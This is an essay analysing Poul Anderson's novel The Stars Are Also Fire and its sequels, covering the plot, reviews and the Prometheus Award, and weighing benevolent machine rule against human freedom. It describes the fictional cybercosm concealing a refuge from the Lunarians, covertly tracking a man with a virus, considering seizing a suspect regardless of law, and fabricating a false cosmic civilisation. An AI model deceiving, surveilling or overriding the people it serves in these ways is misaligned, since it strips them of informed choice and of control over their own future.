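# Poul Anderson's "The Stars Are Also Fire" and resistance to benevolent machine rule

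## The novel, its author and its two storylines

*The Stars Are Also Fire* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Poul Anderson, published by Tor Books in August 1994. It tells two stories in alternating chapters. The first is about the settlement of the Moon. The second is set centuries later, when a network of conscious machines, the cybercosm, in effect governs Earth and the inner Solar System. People there live in peace and prosperity, but a few come into conflict with the machines when they search for information that the authorities want to keep hidden. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly, in its review *The Stars Are Also Fire* (1994), described the problem behind the plot as whether a stable life under benign, superintelligent rule is a utopia or "comfortable slavery".

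### Anderson and the *Harvest of Stars* sequence

Anderson (1926–2001) came from a Scandinavian family, grew up in Minnesota and Texas, and took a degree in physics at the University of Minnesota in 1948. He was already selling stories to magazines when he graduated, and he made his living as a writer from then on. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Anderson, Poul* credits him with about 85 novels and hundreds of stories. He won seven Hugo Awards and three Nebula Awards, the two best-known prizes in the field. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America, which he had once led, gave him its Grandmaster Award in 1997, according to its obituary, SFWA's *RIP* (2001).

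*The Stars Are Also Fire* is the second of four novels set in the same imagined future, after *Harvest of Stars* (1993) and before *Harvest the Fire* (1995) and *The Fleet of Stars* (1997). Anderson did not plan the four together. In a magazine interview excerpted as Locus' *Poul Anderson* (1997), he said that while writing the first book he saw that "certain implications had barely been touched on". He had two revolutions in mind, one in cybernetics and one in biology. He also mentioned the idea, which he did not claim as his own, that people might one day copy at least the basic aspects of a human personality into a machine.

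The first novel is largely about people who leave Earth, while the second is more about those who stay behind, as Michael Grossberg and Victoria Varga observe in *Space exploration, A.I. and freedom*. Those who stay share their world with several kinds of beings that the two revolutions produced.

### Sophotects, downloads and metamorphs

A sophotect is a single conscious machine intelligence. The cybercosm is the network that links the sophotects, and the highest intelligence to arise from it is the Teramind, which some reviewers call the Overmind. Poul Anderson Appreciation (2021), a blog that goes through much of the novel chapter by chapter, quotes a passage saying that sophotects have full legal rights, though Anderson questions whether "rights" in the traditional sense means anything for an inorganic intelligence.

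Downloads are also conscious machines, but each begins as a copy of one particular person. The novel describes how the first important one was made from the entrepreneur Anson Guthrie. While he was still alive, microscopic scanners entered his nervous system, and technicians used their output to program an artificial neural network that was an exact analog of his brain. The download had Guthrie's personality and his memories up to the scan. The original Guthrie then grew old and died, and the download remembers visiting him on his deathbed. A download has no fixed body. When Guthrie's download visits his granddaughter, it temporarily uses a robot and speaks in his voice.

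Metamorphs are beings with altered DNA. Their designers made them for science, industry, war or pleasure, and they have kept reproducing, in some cases long after their original purpose lapsed. Several kinds drink together in the Asilo, a bar in the later story. The Titans descend from infantry bred to go where war machines could not. Chemos can withstand levels of radiation and pollution that no longer occur anywhere. Drylanders store water in their bodies to survive in deserts. Other metamorphs are intelligent animals, including seals that speak an adapted form of English. Any metamorph this intelligent has full legal rights, whether or not its ancestors were human.

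The Lunarians, the metamorphs who matter most to the plot, are people whose altered genes let them live and bear children in the Moon's low gravity. Half of the novel tells how they came to exist.

### The earlier story: Dagny Beynac

The book opens with an unnumbered chapter on Demeter, a planet of Alpha Centauri that humans settle in the first novel, *Harvest of Stars*. After that, the two stories alternate. The even-numbered chapters from 2 to 40, all titled "The Mother of the Moon", tell the earlier story, and the other chapters, up to 46, tell the later one. According to an older set of posts on the same blog, Poul Anderson Appreciation (2015), "The Mother of the Moon" takes place before the main action of *Harvest of Stars*, and the later story takes place between that book's Solar System section and its final chapters at Alpha Centauri.

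The mother of the title is Dagny Beynac, Guthrie's granddaughter. Guthrie founded Fireball Enterprises, a space company whose employees feel a sense of belonging that has become rare on Earth. Dagny supervises the building of Tychopolis, a city on the Moon, and later becomes its mayor. Her city hall is a few rented rooms in the Fireball complex. After a miscarriage on the Moon, she decides that her later children will have altered genes. Other couples make the same choice, and their children and hers are the first Lunarians.

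The Lunarians soon set themselves apart. Two of their young people write a program that generates a language for them, and the Beynac children take new names in it. Anson becomes Brandir, and Gabrielle becomes Verdea. Verdea is the first Lunarian poet, and the novel takes its title from her line "For the stars are also fire", quoted in Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Past And Future* (2021). Anderson complained to Locus that much American science fiction had assumed a single future culture, more or less like the present one but with flashier technology. The Lunarians are plainly an attempt to imagine a different culture. As adults they tend to become either autocratic lords, called Selenarchs, or their loyal retainers.

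While they grow up, Earth is heading for war. Most people in every country can find no real place in a high-technology economy, and resentment builds between this "Low World" and the "High World" that has prospered. The notes in Poul Anderson Appreciation give the order of what follows:

1. A war, the Great Jihad, breaks out. Chaos spreads on Earth and the United Nations collapses.
2. A Lunar Coordinating Committee takes over on the Moon with Fireball's support. The Moon becomes self-sufficient in air, water, food and energy.
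3. The United Nations had prohibited property rights in land beyond Earth. The Committee now grants franchises over lunar territory, and Lunarian lords build castles and domains there.
4. The nations of Earth form a new world government, the World Federation, with the Peace Authority as its enforcement arm. The Moon cooperates with it, but nobody on the Moon can control the Lunarians.

Cooperation gives way to a campaign for independence. Dagny's grandson Erann murders the Governor of Luna, and when she works out how he did it, he neither denies nor regrets it. The Lunarians resent the subsidies, hiring quotas and exemptions that favour the Terrans (people of the original human stock) who live on the Moon. The Terrans are divided. Some support independence to escape Federation restrictions on their businesses. Others, in the Human Defense Union, fear rule by the Selenarchs and propose a militia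 to hold key points until Earth could intervene. The National League wants a democratic republic that remains a member of the Federation.

Dagny is old by this time. She makes a download of herself so that she can retire from public life while the copy goes on advising both peoples. She later dies alone on a trail on the Moon, and the download continues the negotiations.

The most dangerous dispute is over helium-3, which Earth needs for fusion power and which only the Federation may extract on the Moon. Brandir thinks the Lunarians could seize the helium plants and keep exporting, because Earth would prefer trade to war. But the Federation government is already weak and would not survive politically if it allowed the seizure. The download therefore suggests that the Lunarians exchange ships and robots in the asteroid belt for the plants. To avert a civil war, it and Fireball also negotiate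 a buyout of Terrans who would rather leave.

The Moon wins its independence, and Gary McGath credits Dagny with a major part in it in his 1994 review, also titled *The Stars are Also Fire*. She had wanted the download wiped once its work was over, but her son only switched it off.

### Between the two stories

The Moon's independence is temporary. In the centuries between the two stories, the heroes of *Harvest of Stars* escape the human tyranny of the Avantists, and Terran and Lunarian colonists leave for Alpha Centauri. On Earth the Lyudovites, whose name recalls the Luddites, rebel against the growing role of machines and lose. They want to keep humanity in charge and to forbid making fully conscious artificial intelligence.

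The Federation also takes the Moon back, though a Selenarch named Niolente holds out for a time. Before her defeat she sends several missions into deep space and never tells anyone why, but they seem to give her the confidence to keep resisting. When the Federation incorporates the Moon, the Peace Authority seizes all her databases. Officials then announce that some of the files were accidentally wiped before anyone could release them, which is hard to believe.

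Fireball survives only in name, as the Fireball Trothdom. This is one of several nostalgic societies, a fellowship with rituals, social gatherings and a tradition of mutual help. Its head is called "the Rydberg", after Lars Rydberg, a Fireball pilot and Dagny's first child.

### The later story: Lilisaire's search

The second plot starts with the missing files. Lilisaire, a Selenarch of the later period, knows that one of Dagny's sons did not return from an expedition into deep space. She is sure that he had discovered something and that Niolente's missions went out to investigate it. McGath writes that the secret may be the Lunarians' last chance to avoid assimilation, or even extinction, while Kirkus Reviews describes the stake as the Moon's independence. Lilisaire does not yet know what she is looking for, and she sends two Terrans to find out.

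One is Ian Kenmuir, a space pilot who works for the Lunarians. Lilisaire receives him at the centre of a giant artificial diamond, where his slightest movement sets colours flashing around him. His inquiries take him to the centuries-old Guthrie House, where he talks to Matthias, the current Rydberg. Matthias confirms that Lars Rydberg confided a secret to his eldest son, to be kept for a time of great need, and that every Rydberg since has guarded it. He does not tell Kenmuir the secret.

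Her other agent is Aleka Kame, a political activist who belongs to an oceanic community of human beings and intelligent seals. The seals breed and hunt as they please, which conflicts with Earth's planned ecology. Lilisaire offers Aleka "a country of your own" in return for her help. The offer addresses a practical problem, so Aleka does not need to be a rebel to want it. Neither she nor Kenmuir has experience of intrigue, and McGath notes that both are reasonably satisfied with the system they live under. They begin to suspect that something is wrong when they are hunted for making perfectly legal inquiries.

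Venator, a human with a link to the machines, hunts Kenmuir and Aleka for the Teramind. McGath compares him to Javert, the relentless policeman of *Les Misérables*. Grossberg and Varga find him "surprisingly benevolent" for an agent of the cybercosm. Kenmuir and Aleka turn to underground contacts and pass through places like the Asilo as they try to avoid the authorities' surveillance.

The authorities call the secret Proserpina. The blogger suggests that some first-time readers may guess what it means by connecting the two stories, since Dagny's husband Edmond argues in the earlier chapters that a very large asteroid must once have existed.

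### Reception and the Prometheus Award

Reviewers in 1994 mostly liked the book. McGath thought it "magnificent". Kirkus Reviews praised Anderson's storytelling but thought the book had too much politics, sociology and technology. The Publishers Weekly reviewer had disliked the libertarian preaching in *Harvest of Stars*, and preferred this novel because Kenmuir and Aleka are never as sure of the answers as the earlier book's heroes.

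The novel won the 1995 Prometheus Award for the best libertarian science fiction novel of the previous year. Libertarians give individual freedom priority and distrust concentrated power. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Prometheus Awards* recounts that the writer L. Neil Smith created the prize in 1979, that it soon lapsed for lack of money and organisation, and that the society, a group of fans, revived it in 1982. The winner receives a gold coin, which stands for free trade and free minds. File 770's *2017 Prometheus Awards* quotes the society as saying that the award goes to works that "dramatize the perennial conflict between Liberty and Power", among other things. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prometheus Award* describes the field more loosely, as fiction that is at least nominally libertarian or that examines the meaning of freedom.

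The society's members chose the winner by vote. That year they also put his older novel *The Star Fox* into their Hall of Fame, making him the first author to receive both honours at once, according to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Poul Anderson sweeps Prometheus Awards* (1995). The prize carries less weight outside the society. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry on Anderson, none of his novels won an award of any stature until *Genesis* in 2001.

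Two of the novel's rivals in 1995 had more conventional libertarian targets. *Fire in the Mind* (1995), the Libertarian Futurist Society's announcement of the nominees, describes both as near-future dystopias. Dean Koontz's *Dark Rivers of the Heart* is about the horrors of an intrusive state, and Richard Fuller's *Deadly Care* is about a nationalised health service that puts politics before patients. The members passed over both for Anderson's novel, in which the ruling power abhors violence and wants the best for the people it rules.

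## How the cybercosm governs, and in what sense it is benevolent

Benevolent rule aims at its subjects' good and largely secures it, but they can neither remove it nor leave. A tyrant, by contrast, governs for himself, his party or his creed. A welfare state's government may seek its citizens' good as sincerely as any machine does, but voters can dismiss it. One character in *The Stars Are Also Fire* remembers Guthrie saying that Sweden was a "nanny state" when he was young, and that it "got rid of that" and became freer than most countries. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *The Neural Network* (2021) disagrees, because the blogger would not feel freer for having to pay for treatment that Britain's National Health Service provides without charge. Whether or not the change made the Swedes freer, they could vote to reverse it.

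Dagny's download only advises, so it is not a ruler. It suggests terms to Brandir, who can ignore them, and her son eventually switches it off. Nobody in the later story can switch off the cybercosm.

Officially, the cybercosm does little more than advise the World Federation. In the sequel *Harvest the Fire*, Venator denies that it dominates the Federation, but Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Multiverses* (2026) disputes this. Victoria Varga's 1994 review likewise says that a vast computer net runs the world "to perfection". The cybercosm's power is clearest when people want something it opposes. McGath says that it insists on being in control and will not allow any venture that would put humans beyond its reach.

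The machines seem to have gained this power gradually. People developed conscious artificial intelligence, it developed itself further, and human divisions helped it extend its control over nature and society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) describes a similar drift as a risk of real AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human labour and participation. As AI replaces these, people could lose their influence without any machine seizing power. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions could neglect people they no longer need, whereas the cybercosm is conscious and looks after people very well.

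### The case for the cybercosm

In chapter 35, a character sees that everywhere he goes on Earth, people are "free of want, sickness, fear, mind-numbing toil of body or brain". They are also free to live as they choose. Poul Anderson Appreciation points out that readers tend to dismiss this background because the narrative does, by following the individuals who are dissatisfied. Even Kenmuir and Aleka were fairly content before the authorities began to hunt them.

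Venator makes the case most fully in *Harvest the Fire*. He asks himself who in their right minds would want the old world back, and then goes through what was in it:

- war
- poverty
- rampant crime
- disease
- famine
- runaway population growth
- the need to work, however nasty or deadening the work
- mass lunacy
- private misery
- death in less than a hundred years

Venator is hardly neutral. The Kirkus review of *Harvest the Fire* describes him as "sage and loyal". But the blog Poul Anderson Appreciation, which sympathizes with the resisters, calls his account "a very good list of very bad things". The blogger agrees that nobody in their right mind wants war, and objects only that people also want to determine their own lives and that no one should force them to give this up for peace.

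The earlier story strengthens the case for the cybercosm by showing how humans governed when they were in charge. Europe sends troops to impose an order called the Befehl (German for "command") on the Middle East. It later withdraws them, and chaos and fanaticism spread. Poul Anderson Appreciation asks whether the withdrawal or the Befehl itself caused the chaos. Either answer reflects badly on the human governments. The Great Jihad and the collapse of the United Nations follow. Removing the machines would also not necessarily give everybody self-government. On the Moon, the Selenarchs would probably rule instead.

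The cybercosm also leaves room for people who want little to do with it. *The Fleet of Stars*, the last of the four novels, describes a North American republic called Vernal, where people known as Foresters live in villages and isolated houses in the woods. They keep old folkways, and one of their villages has an elected mayor. Citizens are entitled to a regular credit, but cash still circulates, so anyone who doesn't draw the credit can go undetected. The novel is set later than Kenmuir's time, but under the same kind of order. Few human governments have been so relaxed about people who drop out.

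The cybercosm's aims are harder to establish than the benefits it provides. McGath writes that it "seeks the best for mankind". According to Poul Anderson Appreciation, it keeps society stable because its own long-term plans require it to predict what people will do. On that reading, the general welfare is a by-product, and the cybercosm is benevolent more in its effects than in its aims. Chapter 7 includes the sentence "Surely sophotectic intelligence superior to the human knew what was best for humanity." The word "surely" shows that this is trust rather than knowledge. Even if the sentence is true, the cybercosm could know what is best for people without wanting it.

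### Planned ecology

The cybercosm manages the living world as a whole, which brings it into conflict with the seals of Aleka's community, the Keiki Moana. Its argument for limiting their numbers is strong. Venator lists famine and runaway population growth among the problems it has ended, and it cannot easily exempt one species that multiplies as it pleases. To the seals, the limit means an outside power telling them how many young to have. In chapter 5 their alpha bull grunts "So shall flow this tide", and he does not sound willing to negotiate.

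Anderson does not make villains of the people who carry out the plan. In the same chapter, as Poul Anderson Appreciation quotes it, a woman reflects that a man she has met briefly seems decent, and that it is not his fault if his task puts him at odds with her. Opponents of a kind ruler are often in her position, with a grievance but no one in front of them who deserves their anger.

By the time of *Harvest the Fire* the community, the Lahui Kuikawa, has moved to an island in the middle of the Pacific, so the dispute could be settled. Jesse Nicol, the frustrated poet who is that book's hero, is uneasy about another part of the plan. He thinks that eagles and tigers living on narrow, strictly protected ranges are no longer true to their natures. Poul Anderson Appreciation answers that protection is better than extinction, which is true, but Nicol could say the same of human beings under the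 cybercosm and still be unhappy about it. Even the Foresters keep their woods only as long as they maintain them. The forests exist for the sake of the ecology and the climate, and if the Foresters stopped maintaining them, robots and sophotects would take their place.

### Surveillance and pursuit

In chapter 19 Aleka remarks that somebody must be wishing hard that the Covenant did not guarantee privacy. Kenmuir replies that it dates from another era and that he has seen arguments for amending it. Both assume that the Covenant still protects them, but somebody serves Kenmuir a drink containing an artificial virus. The virus spreads through his blood and lets distant eavesdroppers track his location and hear every conversation he has. Poul Anderson Appreciation calls this a violation of his rights under the Covenant.

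The secrecy of the method matters more than its ingenuity. If the Federation amended the Covenant, people would know they had lost their privacy, and some would object. With the virus, the authorities can leave the guarantee in place and ignore it. Kenmuir has the right on paper and also feels free. McGath says the cybercosm is careful to leave people with that feeling.

Venator is a synnoiont, the series' term for a human who serves as an interface with the machines, and his job is to find people whom the system did not predict. This future has a predictive science of society, and a speaker in chapter 7 appeals to its "sociotechnic equations". Venator knows that this science has limits. He reflects that the human mind has a chaotic "dark mathematics" of its own, and that his task is "to hold chaos at bay". Poul Anderson Appreciation comments that others describe this chaos as freedom.

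This is why a hunter pursues two people whose inquiries are lawful. What they might find out could change what other people do. Publishers Weekly calls the pursuit "deadly", which is hard to reconcile with McGath's statement that the cybercosm abhors violence. The two reviews may be describing different stages of the story, since McGath also says that the final confrontation is over ideas and doesn't involve physical force. But a government that hates violence can still frighten people, and it has an obvious reason to prefer methods that cause no physical injury.

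In *Harvest the Fire*, the machines discuss the law among themselves after Lirion, a Lunarian they suspect of conspiracy, arrives on the Moon. An aspect of the central intelligence admits that it is tempted to seize him and extract what he knows from his brain, "legality or no", but decides against it because Lirion may be able to destroy his own brain first and nobody can tell what his disappearance would set off. Venator adds that Lirion may lead them to the other conspirators. As Poul Anderson Appreciation observes, nobody in the conversation says that seizing him would be wrong. The sequel may be harsher on the machines than the 1994 novel, but the virus in Kenmuir's drink in the earlier book already reflects the same thinking.

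### The discovery of Proserpina

The secret Venator is guarding is Proserpina, a small, heavy planetoid that takes about two million years to orbit the Sun. At the time of *Harvest the Fire*, it is passing from the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, into the much more distant Oort Cloud.

Its discovery began with Dagny's husband, Edmond Beynac, who argued for years that the nickel-iron that miners were digging out of the lunar crater Tycho came from the core of a large body that had once orbited in the region of the Asteroid Belt. According to Poul Anderson Appreciation's *The Goddess Of Death* (2021), his son Temerir found the planetoid Edmond had postulated. Two of Edmond's other sons, Brandir and Kaino, went there with two other Lunarians, Ilitu and Etana, in the ship *Beynac*. Kaino died rescuing Ilitu.

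The explorers found a world well suited to their people. Its gravity is 86 per cent of the Moon's, or roughly a seventh of Earth's, which the novel calls "ample for Lunarian health and childbirth". Minerals are abundant and easy to reach. It also has water, ammonia and organic material, and other bodies nearby have more.

Dagny chose the name Proserpina. Etana asked whether she meant the goddess of the dead, because she had lost a son there. Dagny said yes, and added that Proserpina also returns to the living world every spring.

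### The concealment

According to Kirkus Reviews, the cybercosm and Dagny's descendants kept Proserpina secret for centuries. The Rydbergs guarded the secret as a family trust, while the authorities hid it by claiming that Niolente's files had been lost by accident. The claim was hard to believe but useful, because every Selenarch would have known there was something to look for if the authorities had openly refused to publish the files.

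The machines did not invent the secret, and it would be unfair to blame them for all of it, because the Rydbergs and Niolente kept silent too. But the cybercosm can stop other people from looking, which a family keeping a promise cannot do, and it controls the archives they would search.

This hurts the Lunarians most. Terrans cannot complete a pregnancy in the Moon's gravity, which used to put them at a serious disadvantage there. According to the history that Nicol recounts at the start of *Harvest the Fire*, the Federation removed that disadvantage by moving an abandoned space colony into orbit around the Moon so that Terran women could give birth in the colony. Lunarians then became a minority in the only place that was ever theirs, though no one had to attack them or take away their rights. They could not move to Earth, since they have trouble even with the higher accelerations of some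 spacecraft. Proserpina would give them a home where they could have children and nobody could outnumber them.

War is not what threatens the Lunarians, although Proserpina's distance would not protect them from an attack. In chapter 33 Kenmuir hears that Earth could send warheads and blow the whole asteroid to gravel if it had to, and he asks, "Why should it?"

The concealment preserves one part of the definition of benevolent rule, that subjects cannot leave, since the Lunarians do not know there is anywhere to go. But it weakens the claim that the cybercosm aims at its subjects' good. The claim still holds for most people on Earth, who would never want to live on a ball of iron in the dark. It is hard to see how it could hold for the Lunarians, who may be facing extinction as a people while the cybercosm hides a way out from them.

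The cybercosm could answer that it has to consider everyone, and that the peace of the Solar System matters more than the ambitions of a few aristocrats. Governments often argue this way, and sometimes they are right. But a government that argues in public gives the losers a chance to reply, whereas the cybercosm never has to make the argument, because the losers do not know that they have lost anything. The best evidence in its favour is that most of its subjects are content, but its secrecy undermines that evidence, because it has not been willing to find out whether they would still be content if they knew everything.

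### After the secret is out

Lunarians eventually settle Proserpina. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Interstellar Update* (2021) mentions a chapter about the colonists in *The Fleet of Stars*. In *Harvest the Fire*, the colony worries the cybercosm because it shows the Lunarians who stayed behind "that their old wild ways are still alive, still free".

The machines can no longer hide the place, so they withhold the antimatter it needs. The colonists have plenty of iron, but hollowing it out for living space takes a lot of energy, and their antimatter is running low. The Federation used to make antimatter on Mercury but stopped when it had stockpiled enough for its own stable economy. Lirion asks for one large consignment so that the colony can build a factory and make its own. Venator refuses, saying that the colonists moved out there because they wanted no part of the Federation's civilisation,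 that they have nothing to trade, and that they are not dying of hunger or cold.

This would be ungenerous but fair coming from a trading partner. But Venator has a different reason in private, because when Lirion tells him that a new and strange society would shake the Federation out of its stagnation, he thinks that this is "exactly what we fear".

In *The Fleet of Stars* the cybercosm goes further and fabricates evidence of a great cosmic civilisation, so that people will spend their lives entranced by it instead of venturing into the universe themselves. Chuan, another human interface with the machines, has to tell this lie to the hero, Fenn, and cannot look him in the eye. Earlier in the book Chuan listed the ancient horrors that the present order prevents, including unfree speech. Poul Anderson Appreciation asks how people can speak freely if they can think only within a falsehood that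 someone else has planted. The blogger also finds the plot implausible, because a pure intellect ought to tell the truth. That is a complaint about Anderson as well as the machines, since making the cybercosm lie gave him an easier case against a ruler that has ended war and famine.

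## Why some people resist: freedom as the power to leave

Anderson had formed a view of freedom some twenty years before he wrote *The Stars Are Also Fire*. In *Freedom in the Future*, Poole and Scott interviewed him for the libertarian magazine Reason, probably in 1974, since they say he had been writing for 27 years and his first story came out in 1947. He told them he had known dedicated Communists who called themselves free. He thought they were sincere and were hardly misusing the word. They wanted a Communist society and failed to see that other people might not. He had also noticed that ordinary people never do many things the law allows, because their upbringing has made those things distasteful to them. So he proposed that freedom is "being in a cage which reaches further than you want to fly".

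This definition is unusual for someone with libertarian sympathies because it doesn't require the cage to be large. Whether a cage takes away freedom depends on the bird, so a canary can be free in a cage where an eagle would be captive.

Earlier in the interview, Anderson had made a firmer suggestion, to count "the right to get the hell out" among the most basic rights. Poole and Scott had asked him about Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century anarchist who held that the United States Constitution bound only people alive when the country adopted it. Anderson compared this argument to an adolescent's complaint that he never asked to be born. But he said no government should stop anyone from leaving, perhaps not even a person under criminal indictment, although other countries would not have to admit that person. When the interviewers asked whether people could also withdraw their property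 from a government's jurisdiction, he said probably not.

The difference matters for the Lunarians. If they made the Moon independent again, they would be taking territory where Terrans also live, and Anderson's right to leave doesn't clearly cover that. Moving to Proserpina, the planetoid the authorities are hiding, would let them leave without taking territory where others live.

Anderson also valued leaving for its own sake. In *Science Fiction and Freedom*, a speech at a convention in Phoenix, Anderson (1978) said that quick and easy travel was very new in history and that Americans could still lose it. He valued it less for its convenience than because it lets us "realize ourselves fully as human beings".

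### The limits Anderson accepted

Anderson was not an anarchist. He called anarchism "a nice idea as long as only nice people are involved", and he used the history of medieval Iceland to explain his objection. In the ninth century a king brought all of Norway under his rule. Many people, especially powerful noblemen, disliked this and moved to Iceland. Their assemblies, called Things, made law and judged disputes, but nobody had the job of enforcing the judgments. A man who won his case had to collect the fine himself, and he got nothing if the loser was stronger. Weaker people therefore put themselves under the protection of powerful men. Feuds between the strong families grew worse until, in the thirteenth century, one faction sought help from the king of Norway, and Iceland fell under Norwegian rule after all.

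The Lunarians' story is a lot like this one, which Anderson told long before he invented them. In both, proud lords set out for a cold and remote place because a central power has absorbed their country. If he had Iceland in mind when he wrote the novel, he can't have expected Proserpina to become a model republic.

He also accepted restraints for public health and the environment. He told Poole and Scott that a person with typhoid has no right to walk around freely, and that one could fairly argue that landowners have no right to ruin land that later generations will need. He even called the Earth common property "to a certain extent". This puts him partly on the cybercosm's side in its dispute with Aleka's seals. He would presumably have disliked how it imposes its plan on them, but he could not have objected to the idea that one population has to leave room for others.

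The 1978 speech sounds more radical. Anderson listed things he would like to get rid of, including income tax, public schools, conscription, Social Security and all drug prohibitions for adults. But he added that perhaps some of these changes should not happen at all, that careful experiment would show whether they should, and that a wholly free society was "a goal to strive toward".

In the same speech, after complaining about the government's wars, taxes, deficits and central regulation, Anderson said that all this "might perhaps be bearable if it worked". Sixteen years later, in the novel, he invented a government that does work, the cybercosm. His main practical complaint did not apply to it, so he had to see how much of his case against government was left.

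Anderson told Locus in 1997 that his belief in the individual was partly emotional, "a libertarian predilection, a prejudice in favor of individual freedom". The rest was an intellectual distrust of "large, encompassing systems", which he based on the historical record and on chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences at the start become large ones later. Chaos theory gives a reason to doubt that the cybercosm can predict its subjects forever, so its rule may fail. But the theory gives no reason to object to that rule if it succeeds, so much of the objection rests on Anderson's predilection for freedom.

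### Who is free under the cybercosm

By the cage definition, most of the cybercosm's subjects seem free. They live as they choose, and few choose anything it would forbid. In *Harvest the Fire*, as Poul Anderson Appreciation quotes it, the central intelligence observes that little active hostility remains on Earth and that what remains is "ill informed, ill organized". Venator thinks the malcontents are the metamorphs, "Lunarians above all", and a few humans who side with them.

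Jesse Nicol, the poet in that book, is a harder case. He complains that for centuries all art, music and science have been variations on old forms, and he sees no point in writing an imitation *Odyssey*. A reader commenting on Poul Anderson Appreciation's *HARVEST OF STARS* (2026) blames Nicol's frustration on a life in which fewer and fewer things matter, because the machines are taking over the real decisions. Nicol feels caged even though he could go almost anywhere on Earth, and at first he cannot say where he would rather go.

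The Lunarians know much better what they lack, which is a home of their own. Anderson also gives them a different temperament. They grow up among "the naked stone and the scornful stars" rather than waves, clouds and seasons. Poul Anderson Appreciation describes them as unable to cooperate with the original human species or conform to the cybercosm.

The cage definition has a serious flaw. A ruler could make people free in this sense without enlarging the cage, by teaching them not to want to fly. Anderson came close to seeing this when he said that the civilizing process conditions what people want. In *The Fleet of Stars* the machines plan to keep humanity at home with a false vision of a cosmic civilisation. If the plan worked perfectly, nobody would want to leave, and by the cage definition everybody would be free.

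The right to leave is a better standard because it doesn't depend on what people want. A ruler who forbids leaving violates it even if nobody has tried to leave. The Fireball Trothdom, the fellowship that survives from Guthrie's company, keeps the idea alive through a ritual. A small old spaceship called *Kestrel* stands in the grounds of Guthrie House. Presumably most members don't plan to go anywhere, but every year they inspect and clean the ship, recharge its accumulators and give it a blessing that ends "Be always ready to fly".

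### What the resisters want

An essay in the online magazine Strange Horizons on the winners of the Prometheus Award complains that these novels are about rebellion rather than liberty, and that their characters who serve the state are "lying monsters". Anderson's novel also won the award, but it fits this description badly. McGath finds no overt villains in it, "only people clashing over intensely held values". Its rebels are reluctant and don't all want the same thing.

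Lilisaire wants her people to survive. She is an odd champion of liberty, since she is a Selenarch by rank and regards politics as "monkey dealings", beneath a Lunarian. She shows no sign of having a theory of freedom or much interest in how Terrans live. But her grievance is the strongest in the book, because the Lunarians could disappear as a people without any of them doing anything wrong.

Aleka wants a place where her community of humans and seals can live by its own rules. In chapter 33 she recalls Rinndalir, a Selenarch who recruited settlers for the migration to Alpha Centauri. He used to say that even the Oort Cloud was too close to Earth, and that only an interstellar voyage would keep the Federation from eventually swallowing them. "His idea of freedom, not mine," says Aleka, who would rather have an island than go to another star.

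Kenmuir has no people of his own to save, so he starts with less reason to resist than either woman, but being hunted gives him one. If the authorities will chase a man for asking lawful questions, the answers must be important, and he has to decide whether he is entitled to make them public. Publishers Weekly describes him and Aleka as racing against "their own consciences" as well as against Venator. His doubts do him credit, because he can see that the order he may disturb has been good to nearly everyone.

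The Lyudovites, who rebelled and lost long before Kenmuir's time, had a different aim from all three. The blog Poul Anderson Appreciation quotes their creed from chapter 11. They wanted to keep humanity in charge, forbid fully conscious artificial intelligence, and have people "Stop before it is too late" and then consider how much automation was desirable. The blog contrasts them with the rebels in the background of Frank Herbert's *Dune*, who won and replaced computers with specially trained human calculators.

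Emigrating to Proserpina would not have satisfied the Lyudovites, who wanted to settle who would govern Earth. By Kenmuir's time their cause is harder to defend, because sophotects now exist and have full legal rights. Putting humanity back in charge would mean subduing or destroying conscious beings.

### Kenmuir's choice

According to Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Surprises And Inconclusiveness* (2018), the machines use the forces of the state to track down the two agents, but when they catch one of them, apparently Kenmuir, they try only to persuade him. The blogger calls this a "fundamental moral change" in the affairs of Earth. He still blames the machines for suppressing information, which he thinks breaks Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction.

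The disagreement turns out to be about the very distant future. Poul Anderson Appreciation sets out the two possibilities. Free humans and downloads could use nanotechnology to fill the universe with organic life, which would last as long as the stars do. Machine intelligence hopes to last longer, and has a plan for either way the universe might end:

- If the universe runs down, the sophotects will live on energy from disintegrating black holes and particles.
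- If the universe collapses, they will fit an infinite number of thoughts into the finite time that remains.

The cybercosm believes that a cosmos full of organic life would be unpredictable, and that this could spoil mind's chance of surviving. So it wants to keep humanity where it can predict what people will do.

McGath calls these "two irreconcilable views of life", and the later books illustrate them. In *The Fleet of Stars*, Chuan explains that a highly evolved sophotect is "pure mind", which seeks goodness, truth and beauty and has desires that do not come from instinct. In *Harvest the Fire*, Lirion tells Venator that without more energy the colonists on Proserpina will be prisoners of sameness. Venator asks whether they have "no inner resources". Lirion replies that abstractions and mental constructs may be enough for a machine but not for living creatures.

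Anderson had once said something similar to what Venator says here. When Poole and Scott asked whether settling the oceans, the Moon or Mars would make people freer, he answered that the other planets were not very desirable real estate. Unless someone invented an interstellar drive, he said, people would have to start finding "the frontiers within ourselves", and he saw no reason why they couldn't. The novel associates this inward frontier with the machines and the outward one with the rebels.

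Varga writes that Kenmuir has to choose for all humanity between human freedom and "soulless, machine perfection". She doesn't reveal his answer, but the Lunarians have settled Proserpina by the time of the sequel, so he presumably refused to help keep the secret. Venator accepts the result calmly and treats the unruly settlers beyond the planets as something new that the cybercosm's plans must allow for. Poul Anderson Appreciation notes that the larger question remains open.

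A choice "for all humanity" ought to make a libertarian uneasy. Nobody elected Kenmuir, and he knows much less than the machines. His best defence is that revealing Proserpina is less presumptuous than helping to hide it, because by hiding it he would decide for every Lunarian who might have gone there. Once he reveals it, they can decide for themselves, and everyone else can argue about what to do next.

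Dagny's download leaves in another way, by being erased. Dagny had wanted this, but her son switched the download off instead of wiping it. Many years later someone wakes it. It is confused, answers a question and is finally wiped.

### The argument and its first two premises

Anderson never sets out the case against the cybercosm as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it from the novel and his interviews:

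1. Freedom includes pursuing ends that the ruler did not choose.
2. Some people's ends lie beyond any ruler's reach.
3. This ruler will not let them go.

Therefore the ruler must thwart or deceive these people, even if it is kind to everyone else. The third premise depends on what the cybercosm has to fear from letting people go, but we can test the first two against the characters.

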